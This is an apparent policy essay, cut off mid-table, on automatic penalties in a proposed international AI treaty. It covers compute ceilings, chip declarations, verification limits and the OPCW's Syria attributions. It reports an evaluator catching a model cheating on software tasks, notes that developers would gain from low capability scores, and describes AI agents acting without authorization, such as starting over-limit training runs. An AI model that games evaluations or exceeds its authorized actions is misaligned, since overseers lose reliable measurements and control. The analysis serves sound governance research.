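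Some breaches can be described in advance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach. But it had earlier placed radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether those complied. Chayes and Chayes (1993), who describe this case in *On Compliance*, also warn that precise rules create loopholes. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so in the Nixon years American trade lawyers invented an arrangement in which Japanese steel firms "volunteered" to limit their own sales. In unclear cases somebody has to interpret the rule, and enforcers who would lose 3 by punishing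 an ally have a reason to read it in the ally's favour.

The premise that the future will resemble the foreseen cases is weaker, especially for AI. If the value of a breach rose from 10 to 20, the penalty of 15 would deter nobody even with perfect detection, but the rule would still oblige the enforcers to punish allies. The value of an illicit training run could easily double between the signing of a treaty and its first test. A rule can also punish a state that has begun to cooperate. Sanctions on every state with a secret weapons programme would have hit Libya while it was handing over its equipment. Even Kydland and Prescott would allow quick changes to a rule in an emergency, and treaty drafters often add escape clauses, which let a party lawfully suspend an obligation.

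To discourage governments from rewriting rules when they become inconvenient, Kydland and Prescott propose that Congress legislate the rules for money and taxes, with any change taking effect only two years later, too late to help with the problem of the moment. A similar delay in a treaty would stop the enforcers from changing the rule to rescue an ally that had already broken it. Formally amending a treaty is already slow, because every government has to ratify the change and a dissatisfied one can block it or stay out. Reinterpreting a treaty is quicker. Chayes and Chayes recall that the Reagan administration, which wanted to test missile defences in space, tried to reinterpret the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty rather than leave it and face the political consequences.

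Governments can also weaken a rule when they write it. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) argues that political leaders do this in trade agreements. They know they will sometimes want to protect a domestic industry, so they set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when it matters. In the example, they might choose a penalty of 11, which would deter a breach worth 10 if detection were nearly certain but permit one worth 12.

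To test the claim about joining, suppose each state loses 12 when the other does what the treaty forbids. Without a treaty, both do it, and each ends up at 10 − 12 = −2.

| Arrangement | Rival | Ally |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | −2 | −2 |
| Treaty with discretionary enforcement | −12 | 10 |
| Treaty with a binding rule | 0 | 0 |

The rival would refuse the discretionary treaty, under which it complies while the ally cheats, but would sign the binding one. The ally would sign either but would bargain hard for discretion. So the premise holds for states that expect the council to favor others, but not for a state that has little to fear from what others do. If the ally lost only 4 from the rival's activity, its payoff without a treaty would be 6, and it would turn down a binding rule that gave it 0. A country well ahead in AI might see itself in that position.

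Experience gives this premise some support. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the 1990s without the new WTO's more automatic retaliation, which reduced the risk that other states would exploit them. They also suggest that deep agreements may have to be limited to a small number of states that will seldom need to cheat, but say they do not know whether this trade-off between depth and size is real.

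### Whether penalties are what secures compliance

The argument so far assumes that states comply because they fear a penalty, which many treaty scholars think is mostly wrong. *Paths to Compliance* (2003) distinguishes enforcement theorists, who rely on monitoring and sanctions, from management theorists, who treat compliance as a problem to solve together. Both camps accept that states usually keep their treaties. The political scientist Simmons notes that even some leading realists, who explain foreign policy by power and interest, grant that compliance with international law is fairly widespread.

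Chayes and Chayes, the best-known members of the managerial school, argue that governments rarely breach treaties deliberately. Governments take years to negotiate a treaty and shape it to their interests. Once it is in force, officials follow it by routine because they do not have time to reassess the advantages and disadvantages of every rule, and anyone who proposes an open violation has to persuade colleagues who regard the treaty as law. Most failures to comply come from unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time that social and economic change takes. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of the parties had fully met its reporting requirement, and most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

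A penalty of 15 would not help a country that lacks the staff to count its emissions. Chayes and Chayes would offer it assistance, and would deal with most other cases by clarifying the rules, publishing what states do, and pressing a suspected offender to explain itself until it runs out of excuses. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion, as they partly admit. They say that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and that they assume a general tendency to comply because the assumption is useful. They make an exception for egregious cases. They also concede that a state's incentives may change between signing and having to comply, which is time inconsistency on the breacher's side.

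Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties but question what this proves. They imagine a school board member checking whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts about as many mistakes in each, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her own orchestras have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose treaties they can keep, so the question is how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

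By this measure many arms control agreements were shallow. The first strategic arms agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor let each side increase its missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues also model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation for any cheating is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying as the treaty gets deeper. The same is true in the ally and rival example. If a stricter treaty raised the value of a breach from 10 to 14, the detection probability would have to exceed 93 per cent.

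The clearest counterexamples to this reply are the agreements that cut intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic warheads at the end of the Cold War. These agreements were deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody can say what it would have done without the agreements. That may be right, but it allows them to set these cases aside. They also agree that strongly enforced treaties are rare, so there are few cases for checking whether enforcement made deep agreements possible.

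Both schools claim the control of oil pollution from tankers as a success. For more than two decades, treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which any port inspector could see, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes credit the change to a rule that authorities could easily monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Since detection and the penalty improved together, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

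The condition for deterrence in the example, that the detection probability times the penalty must exceed the gain from a breach, is compatible with both schools. Transparency raises the detection probability, and assistance lowers the gain by making compliance easier. If the gain is small, transparency and assistance may be enough. The limits that Scher and colleagues propose for AI would make the gain large, because developers would have to give up training runs of a size they had already carried out. Good compliance with shallower treaties is little evidence that states would comply with those limits. A secret training run above the ceiling would also be the kind of egregious case for which even Chayes and Chayes allow sanctions.

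## Choosing AI obligations that can trigger a penalty

The tanker rules first limited discharges, which nobody could monitor across an ocean, and later required ballast tanks, which any port inspector could see. People drafting an AI agreement could similarly attach the penalty to what they fear, such as a dangerous model, or to something related that inspectors can check, such as an unregistered stock of chips.

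### Four tests

Under an automatic trigger nobody weighs the doubtful cases, so the obligation has to produce few of them. Four tests help to pick out obligations of this kind:

1. Inspectors can count it. A breach is a number above a limit, or a plain yes or no.
2. Two inspectors would agree. An American and a Chinese inspector with the same evidence would write the same finding.
3. Inspectors can tie it to a state. One government is clearly answerable, even if a company did the act.
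4. Inspectors can see it in time. They learn of it within the response window.

None of the tests mentions intent. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues removes the question by requiring the parties to assume that any unauthorized AI development that breaks the limits aims at superintelligence.

The table applies the tests to seven obligations that drafters have proposed or discussed.

| Obligation | Countable? | Would two inspectors agree? | Tied to a state? | Seen in time? |
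|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Yes, by serial number | Mostly, except on what forms one cluster | Yes, the state where the chips are | Only if the undeclared site is large |
| Reporting chip transfers | Yes, chip by chip | Yes, if the records are good | Yes, the last state that listed the chip | Yes for new chips, less so for those already sold |
| Admitting inspectors | Yes, in hours since the request | Yes, unless access is partial | Yes | At once |
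| Training below a compute threshold | Yes, in FLOP | At monitored sites, within a margin | Yes, unless one run uses chips in several states | At monitored sites; elsewhere perhaps after the run |
| Staying below a dangerous capability | A score is, danger is not | Often not | Yes, the developer's state | Only once the model exists |
| Banning research | No | Not near the boundary | Partly, as teams cross borders | Seldom, if the team is small |
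| Following deployment rules | Whether a test took place, yes | Not on whether safeguards are adequate | Less clearly, if servers and users are abroad | For large services, yes |

### Declarations, transfers and access

The draft gives each party 120 days to list its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, including the location, type and number of the chips, and requires an updated list at least every 90 days. An H100-equivalent is a computing speed of 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, which lets inspectors compare chips from different makers. Inspectors could check the list against the chips in the racks, but they would have more trouble deciding what counts as one cluster. Chips in the same building or linked above a set data rate count as one, but the definition also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", which two inspectors could read differently.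 Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they leave the exact definition to an annex.

A party that wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body. By default, the body approves sales between parties and refuses sales to outsiders. If a chip goes missing, inspectors can identify the last state that listed it. Drafters could hold that state responsible regardless of what happened to the chip, which would avoid disputes over who smuggled it. This would be harsh on a government whose customs officers were deceived, so the penalty for a few lost chips should be small.

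Refusing entry is the easiest breach to establish. Under the draft, a state has 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a site suspected of prohibited activity. Inspectors only need to record the time and whether they got in. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. With such a clause, the IAEA could have reported a breach while Syria was refusing visits. It could also have done so in South Korea's case if the visits South Korea refused had been compulsory.

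The draft weakens this trigger for the two states that matter most, the United States and China. Its Executive Council has to agree to each challenge inspection by consensus, so either state could block an inspection of its own territory before the 24 hours began. Continuous monitoring of declared sites needs no such vote, and a penalty for shutting inspectors out of those sites would apply to both states. Drafters would still have to list which rooms, records and staff the inspectors may see, because a government can admit them to a building but keep them out of one hall. The list would vary by site, since the draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres.

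### The arithmetic of the training ceiling

The draft's three main numbers (the ban above 10^24 FLOP, the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP and the 16-chip limit on undeclared clusters) depend on one another. The 16-chip limit is meant to make a banned run impractically slow on unmonitored chips.

An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in an 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that, so 16 chips together perform about 1.58 × 10^16:

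- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Somebody with a lawful, undeclared cluster could therefore pass the monitoring line in a week but would need two years for the banned run. The draft also limits further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips would reach that in 73 days, so the 16-chip line protects this limit much less well.

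Inspectors would count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the total by switching to a less precise number format. But the definitions do not settle whether several rounds of further training on one model count together towards the limit. If a developer ran three rounds of 4 × 10^22 operations each, one inspector could treat them as three lawful runs and another as a single run 20 per cent over the limit.

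Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a party must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. At a declared site, it would be easy to see whether a party had started without approval. But either government's inspectors may withhold approval at their discretion. A state that went ahead after its rival refused in bad faith would still be in breach, and an automatic penalty would punish it for the rival's decision.

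### Why a fixed number goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, who is also a co-author of the draft, cites estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold reductions a year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and at the faster rate in under 14 months. Sixteen undeclared chips could then train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, about two years' progress at once.

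The ceiling would therefore have to come down over time, and it could hardly go back up, because developers would still know the cheaper methods. Under the draft, the technical body tests the models that parties train with permission, which shows how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of computation. Its Director-General can lower the ceiling immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, where each member has a veto, approves it. The United States or China could thus restore the old ceiling by withholding approval. A sudden change also complicates an automatic penalty, because a training run that was lawful when it began could be over the limit when it ended. The penalty clause would have to specify which date counts.

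Drafters could instead write the decline into the treaty, with a ceiling that falls by two thirds every year unless the Council agrees to hold it. Governments would know years ahead what they were accepting. But the estimates differ so widely that the schedule could be far too slow, so the treaty would still need an emergency power.

Lowering the ceiling would also require lowering the 16-chip limit. If the ceiling were cut to a third, 16 chips could reach it in eight months, and the limit would have to fall to about five chips to restore the two-year delay. Scher and colleagues already expect sites with fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find, and they chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

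### What inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten examine which parts of verification would still work if the threshold fell. They divide verification into monitoring chips known to inspectors, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared existing chips.

Monitoring known chips still works well at lower thresholds, because inspectors deal with each chip individually and, as a last resort, can have the site's power cut. Tracking new chips also still works, because the supply chain is narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Lower thresholds would make both tasks more expensive, because more people could break the rules, but neither has a clear size at which it stops working.

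Undeclared sites do become easier to find at about 10,000 H100s, because at that size the cooling plant distinguishes a data centre from other buildings on satellite images. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial property, and there are many more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. In the satellite study they rely on, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They caution that this is a single study using public material and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that inspectors cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively hiding it. Two of the eight proposals they compared contain no measure for finding hidden sites.

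Researchers know much more about who owns chips than about where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. The sites it has identified hold only 15 per cent, about 3 million. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so governments with legal powers would locate many more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Some of those may belong to companies that publish little. An automatic penalty for untraced chips would treat poor records as proof of a breach and fall hardest on countries whose companies disclose least.

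These limits matter because a banned run can be short. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and 10,000 chips in 28 hours. Inspectors who depended on satellites would probably learn of a run at a hidden site only after it had finished, if at all. A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce. Four of the eight proposals name a ceiling, and two of those set it at 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would take 10,000 chips more than three years. Finishing it in four months would take about 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. But that ceiling permits a thousand times more computation than the draft does.

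For hidden sites, then, it makes more sense to penalize the undeclared cluster than the training run, because the run is over in days and the cluster stays in breach for as long as it exists. Suppose inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden site. They have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it during a 12-day run, but a 66 per cent chance of finding it within three years. The three-year chance is almost the two thirds at which a penalty of 15 begins to deter a breach worth 10 in the earlier example of the ally and the rival. Finding the cluster after a model has been trained would not undo the model, so the penalty would work only by discouraging states from building the site.

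At declared sites, it is hard to know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states will probably be able to get round the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are available sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain. The study covers only activity that uses thousands of chips for months, and the same methods may not catch anything smaller. In the early years, a finding would therefore depend heavily on inspectors who are physically present and can order the chips turned off.

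### Why capability scores make poor triggers

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities than the computation used to train it, because capabilities are more closely tied to the danger. They settled for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Only a model that already exists could therefore break a capability limit, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

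Measuring a finished model is also difficult. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

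| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours |

According to R&D World, METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, by the lowest figure, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

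If a treaty had capped the time horizon at 40 hours, a working week, Sol would have complied under METR's usual rule and been in breach under the other two. Drafters could specify in the treaty that METR's usual rule applies, but inspectors would still have to agree on which attempts were cheating. A model that got its results by exploiting loopholes would also receive a low score, even though its skill at finding them might be part of what made it dangerous.

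A treaty penalty would also make developers want low scores on the test, although they now like high ones. Developers control much of what the evaluator sees. For this evaluation, OpenAI supplied access to the model, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Treaty inspectors would need a right of access and a right to report without the developer's consent.

Test scores can still be useful without triggering a penalty. Under the draft, the technical body may pause a monitored run if the model shows worrying abilities, and it may use test results to decide whether the thresholds need to change. A mistaken pause delays the developer, but that delay is much easier to put right than mistaken sanctions on its country.

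### Research bans and deployment rules

The draft bans research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence, including training methods that would "significantly" increase a model's abilities. Both phrases require judgement, and a division of the technical body would decide what they cover and revise those decisions over time. The number of people to watch is manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project but concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape attention. Barnett adds that states may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors, in which case even a state with no secret research could not prove that it had none.

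Some parts of a research ban can still be counted. Inspectors can determine whether a government has set up the national agency the draft requires, or whether it let them interview a researcher on an agreed list. A refused interview could trigger a penalty in the same way as a refused inspection.

Deployment rules divide in a similar way. Baker and colleagues consider a rule that would require developers to test frontier models at regular intervals for risks to international security. Inspectors can record that a developer skipped a test. But if the rule forbids release when the results show an unmanageable risk, someone has to decide which risks are manageable. Inspectors largely can't monitor small-scale use, because a model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on a handful.

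### When an AI agent breaks the rule

In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things that the companies running them had not authorized. Most such acts would fall outside the draft's numerical limits. For example, an agent that broke into a foreign company's computers would not exceed any limit on chips or training. But an agent could use its developer's chips to start a training run that exceeded the limit, and inspectors would then find a breach that no person had ordered.

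Governments are not usually responsible under international law for what private companies do, but they can be responsible for failing to prevent something they promised to prevent. One article of the draft obliges a party not to "permit" any entity in its jurisdiction to train above the ceiling, and another obliges it to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence. If a company carried out a banned training run without the government's knowledge, the government could plausibly say that it had not permitted the run, but it couldn't say that it had prevented it.

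A good reason to count the run as the state's breach is that a government could otherwise blame an agent for a run it had wanted, and inspectors would again have to judge intent. But a state that finds the run, stops it and reports it should not be punished as if it had hidden it, or the next state will not report its own. The draft already requires a party that discovers an oversized run to halt it and tell the technical body, but it sets no deadline. Drafters could add one of, say, 72 hours from when the site's monitors record the excess. The run would be a breach whoever or whatever started it, but the state would face the penalty only if it missed the deadline. A government that kept reporting runaway agents at the same company would call for a different response, because it would clearly not be preventing them.

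An agent might also use rented chips in another country. The simplest rule would hold the chips' host state responsible, because the chips are on its list and its officials can switch them off. The developer's state could have a separate duty to help.

### Matching the consequence to the obligation

An automatic penalty suits four breaches: shutting inspectors out of a declared site, sending chips to a non-member without approval, exceeding the training ceiling at a monitored site, and keeping a large undeclared cluster. For undeclared clusters, drafters could require declaration above 16 chips but make the penalty automatic only above, say, 1,000, which nobody accumulates by accident. A cluster of 17 chips could be a university's mistake, and inspectors would find so few clusters of that size that the penalty would fall on whoever happened to be caught. Smaller undeclared clusters would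 still need some consequence, such as compulsory registration, or states would avoid the penalty by building many sites of 900 chips.

A duty to explain fits findings that may have an innocent cause, such as missing serial numbers, power use that does not match the declared work, chips with no known owner, or a capability score above an agreed line. The draft gives an accused party five days to clarify a concern. Inspectors can check whether an answer arrived on time, so a failure to answer could trigger an automatic penalty even where the original finding could not. People would still have to judge whether the answer is convincing.

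Judgement is also unavoidable in deciding whether research was prohibited, whether a model is dangerous, whether its safeguards are adequate, and how to treat an AI agent's attack on another country. These questions are the closest to the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. Drafters can attach automatic penalties to breaches of related procedures, such as skipping a test or refusing an interview, but a state could run every test, admit every inspector and still build something dangerous.

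## Choosing who makes the finding

Someone has to make the finding even when inspectors can establish a breach by counting. If a penalty follows automatically from the finding, governments that want to shield an ally or hurt a rival will put pressure on whoever makes it. That person or body is insulated to the extent that governments cannot influence what it reports.

### A checklist for insulation

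Drafters can ask six questions about any proposed finder:

1. Who appoints and dismisses its head? The safest arrangement is a single fixed term, with dismissal only for listed kinds of misconduct and after a tribunal has heard the case. A head who needs governments' votes for a second term has a reason to please them.
2. Who controls the money? A finder is exposed if one state pays a large share, or if governments have to agree on the budget every year.
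3. Who can open a case? Inspectors who must wait for a complaint will investigate only the states that another government is willing to accuse.
4. Who controls access? If the accused state can keep inspectors out at no cost, it can prevent the finding.
5. Must the finder publish? Governments will lobby a head who may hold a report back. A deadline for sending it to every party removes that choice.
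6. May it name the culprit? A report that a breach occurred cannot trigger a penalty until somebody identifies the offender.

Insulation protects a careless or biased finder as well as an honest one, so the treaty also needs a way to correct mistakes that does not involve governments, such as a review of the evidence by outside scientists.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what happens when some of these protections are missing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has applied it since 1997. All 193 members sit in its Conference, and a smaller Executive Council supervises the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors. The Conference appoints the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, for four years and may renew the term once. The Secretariat must tell the Council of any doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve with the state concerned.

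### Syria and the power to name the culprit

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks. When reports of attacks continued, the Director-General of the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in April 2014. It could establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but its mandate barred it from saying who. Under Article IX of the convention, inspectors investigate whether a member state has used a chemical weapon (International Peace Institute, 2017). The mission rested instead on the OPCW's general authority, so the Director-General could open an investigation but could not use it to assign responsibility.

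In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN and OPCW team, to identify those responsible wherever the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used. The team blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015. It also blamed the Islamic State group for attacks at Marea and Um-Housh, which counts against the charge that it had decided on the culprit beforehand.

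The mechanism's weakness was that the Council had to renew its mandate every year. A late renewal in 2016 stopped its work for months, and many experienced staff left. In October 2017 Russia vetoed the next renewal. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, the Russian ambassador said that the Council should first read the mechanism's next report, due two days later, and that Russia would accept clear evidence of guilt. In that report, the mechanism held Syria responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed renewal again on 16 November and blocked even a 30-day extension on the 17th, so the mechanism expired at midnight.

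Russia said it objected to flaws in the mechanism's methods. The objection had some substance, since Egypt, which voted for renewal, also wanted better methods and visits to the sites of attacks. But the 30-day extension would have given the Secretary-General 20 days to propose changes to those methods. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017), the American ambassador complained that this provision was virtually the same as wording in Russia's own draft.

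Britain and its partners then took the matter to the OPCW's Conference, where no government has a veto. A decision there needs two thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions don't count. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to instruct the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria and report to the Council and the UN Secretary-General. Opponents would have needed 42 votes to block the decision. The counts below come from UN meeting records, the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, The Moscow Times (2018) and DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021).

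| Date | Body | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Renew the joint mechanism for a year | 11–2–2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew it for 30 days | 12–2–1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Let the Secretariat identify perpetrators | 82–24–26 | Adopted |
| 20 November 2018 | OPCW Conference | Curb that power | 30–82, others abstaining or absent | Rejected |
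| 21 April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87–15–34 | Adopted |
| 9 July 2026 | OPCW Executive Council | Restore Syria's rights | No vote (consensus) | Adopted |

The Secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. In April 2020 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on Ltamenah in March 2017. Later reports covered Saraqib and Douma, and a January 2026 report covered a 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita. SNHR, a Syrian human rights organization, counts six attacks that the team has attributed to the forces of President Bashar al-Assad.

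### What the findings changed

The Ltamenah finding led to a penalty through an almost mechanical test. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare its remaining weapons, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The Director-General had to report within 100 days whether Syria had done so. He reported that it had done none of the three. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office, the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights.

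The Conference probably would not have gone that far on accusations from Western governments alone. Votes against action fell from 24 in 2018 to 15 in 2021, although the two proposals were different and some governments may have found abstaining more comfortable. But the finding came three years after the attacks, and the penalty a year after that. The penalty was also slight, since Syria lost one vote among 193 and remained bound by the whole convention. DW called it largely symbolic.

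Governments did not wait for the findings before taking the heavier measures. The United States attacked a Syrian air base in 2017, months before the joint mechanism reported on Khan Shaykhun. The United States, Britain and France launched air strikes after the attack on Douma in April 2018, but the OPCW did not conclude that a chemical attack had taken place there until March 2019. These governments relied on their own judgement of who was guilty. The Security Council could have imposed sanctions on Syria, but it never passed a resolution on the joint mechanism's results. The Russian Embassy in Nepal pointed this out in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), arguing that the OPCW should not discuss the results either.

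The findings also did not make Assad's government comply. It dismissed the Saraqib report as fabricated and kept the team out. Inspectors gained real access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the OPCW described the help it received on Kafr Zeita as Syria's first cooperation with such an investigation, according to Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*. So insulated findings changed what governments did only in the one body where no state could block them, and that body could impose only a mild penalty. The findings may matter more in court, because the Secretariat must give its information to the UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions. The team identified four suspects in the Douma case but did not name them publicly.

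Ending the penalty was also meant to depend on a finding. Under the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed all the measures. The new government opened sites and handed over documents, but according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised were still unresolved on 29 June 2026. In November 2025, the Conference had already let the Executive Council restore the rights at its discretion, even if that condition had not been met. The OPCW decision, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), disclaims any precedent. The Council restored the rights on 9 July 2026, a day after the United States announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

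This is hard to call favouritism, since the government that had used the weapons was gone and its successor was helping to find them. But states did replace a technical test with a political one when the technical result was inconvenient. The change may also have protected the Secretariat, because under the old rule governments eager to reward Damascus would have had a reason to press the Director-General to call unfinished work complete.

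### How governments punish a finder

The most direct method is to remove the head of the inspecting body. José Bustani was the OPCW's first Director-General, and members had unanimously re-elected him in 2000. The United States then accused him of mismanagement and campaigned for his dismissal. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, because OPCW inspections there would have weakened the American case for war. On 22 April 2002, a special session of the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

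The convention contained no procedure for dismissing a Director-General. In 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded Bustani damages, but by then his successor was in office. The 48 votes for dismissal came from about a third of the members. If the convention had required two thirds of all members to approve a dismissal, abstentions would have counted in his favour and the motion would have failed by a wide margin.

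Governments can also put pressure on an investigating body through its budget. The United States, which paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, suggested it might withhold its contribution during the campaign against Bustani. In November 2018, when the Secretariat was setting up its attribution team, Russia and its allies challenged the OPCW's budget, which members usually adopted by consensus. A short mandate does similar damage without a budget vote, as the joint mechanism's loss of staff in 2016 showed.

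Accusations of bias are easy to make and sometimes worth investigating. Syria's ambassador called the 2018 decision politicized and said it had no legal basis. In a more serious charge, two former OPCW employees leaked material and accused the organization of altering its original findings on Douma to make them more convincing. According to TRENDS MENA, the OPCW replied that its investigators had pursued the alternative scenarios suggested by Syria and other states and found no concrete information to support them. A fact-finding body that publishes its methods and lets inspectors record dissent can better answer such charges than one that relies on its reputation.

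An accused state can deny investigators access even if it has no allies. Assad's government did this to the OPCW's attribution team, and Iran did it to the IAEA secretariat in 2025. The best protection is to make refusal itself a breach, as an AI agreement could do for chip inspections.

### Whether automatic penalties raise the pressure

There is a good argument that automatic triggers increase the pressure on whoever makes the finding. Suppose that a finding against a state with powerful friends leads to a penalty of 15 only one time in five. The state expects to lose 3, so it would spend up to 3 on stopping the report. If the penalty becomes automatic, it would spend up to 15. For a state without friends, which governments already punish nine times in ten, the figure rises only from 13.5 to 15. An automatic trigger therefore adds most to the pressure from well-connected states, which are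 also most able to cut a budget or remove a director. One warning is the World Trade Organization, where the United States has blocked appointments to the appeal body, whose rulings could lead almost automatically to retaliation.

On the opposite view, governments attack those who make findings even when no penalty follows automatically. Russia ended the joint mechanism although its reports triggered no automatic penalty and Russia could have vetoed any sanctions based on them. Bustani was removed though he had not accused anyone of a breach. Being named in public is damaging enough that governments want to prevent it. Discretion also gives them more wording to fight over, as when the United States pressed ElBaradei to write "non-compliance".

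Both arguments can be right, because a trigger gives states more reason to interfere with a finding, but a narrow finding is harder to interfere with. If the finding is that a state did not admit inspectors within 24 hours, the gate log can establish this, and even a director under heavy pressure could do little to distort it. Attributing a gas attack took the OPCW years of interviews, sample analysis and inference. Attaching an automatic penalty to such a finding would invite interference at every stage, so drafters would do better to require a separate determination before any penalty applies.

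### Who could make findings about AI

An AI agreement would not have to start from nothing, but each of the existing candidates fails several items on the checklist.

| Possible finder | Who appoints it | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
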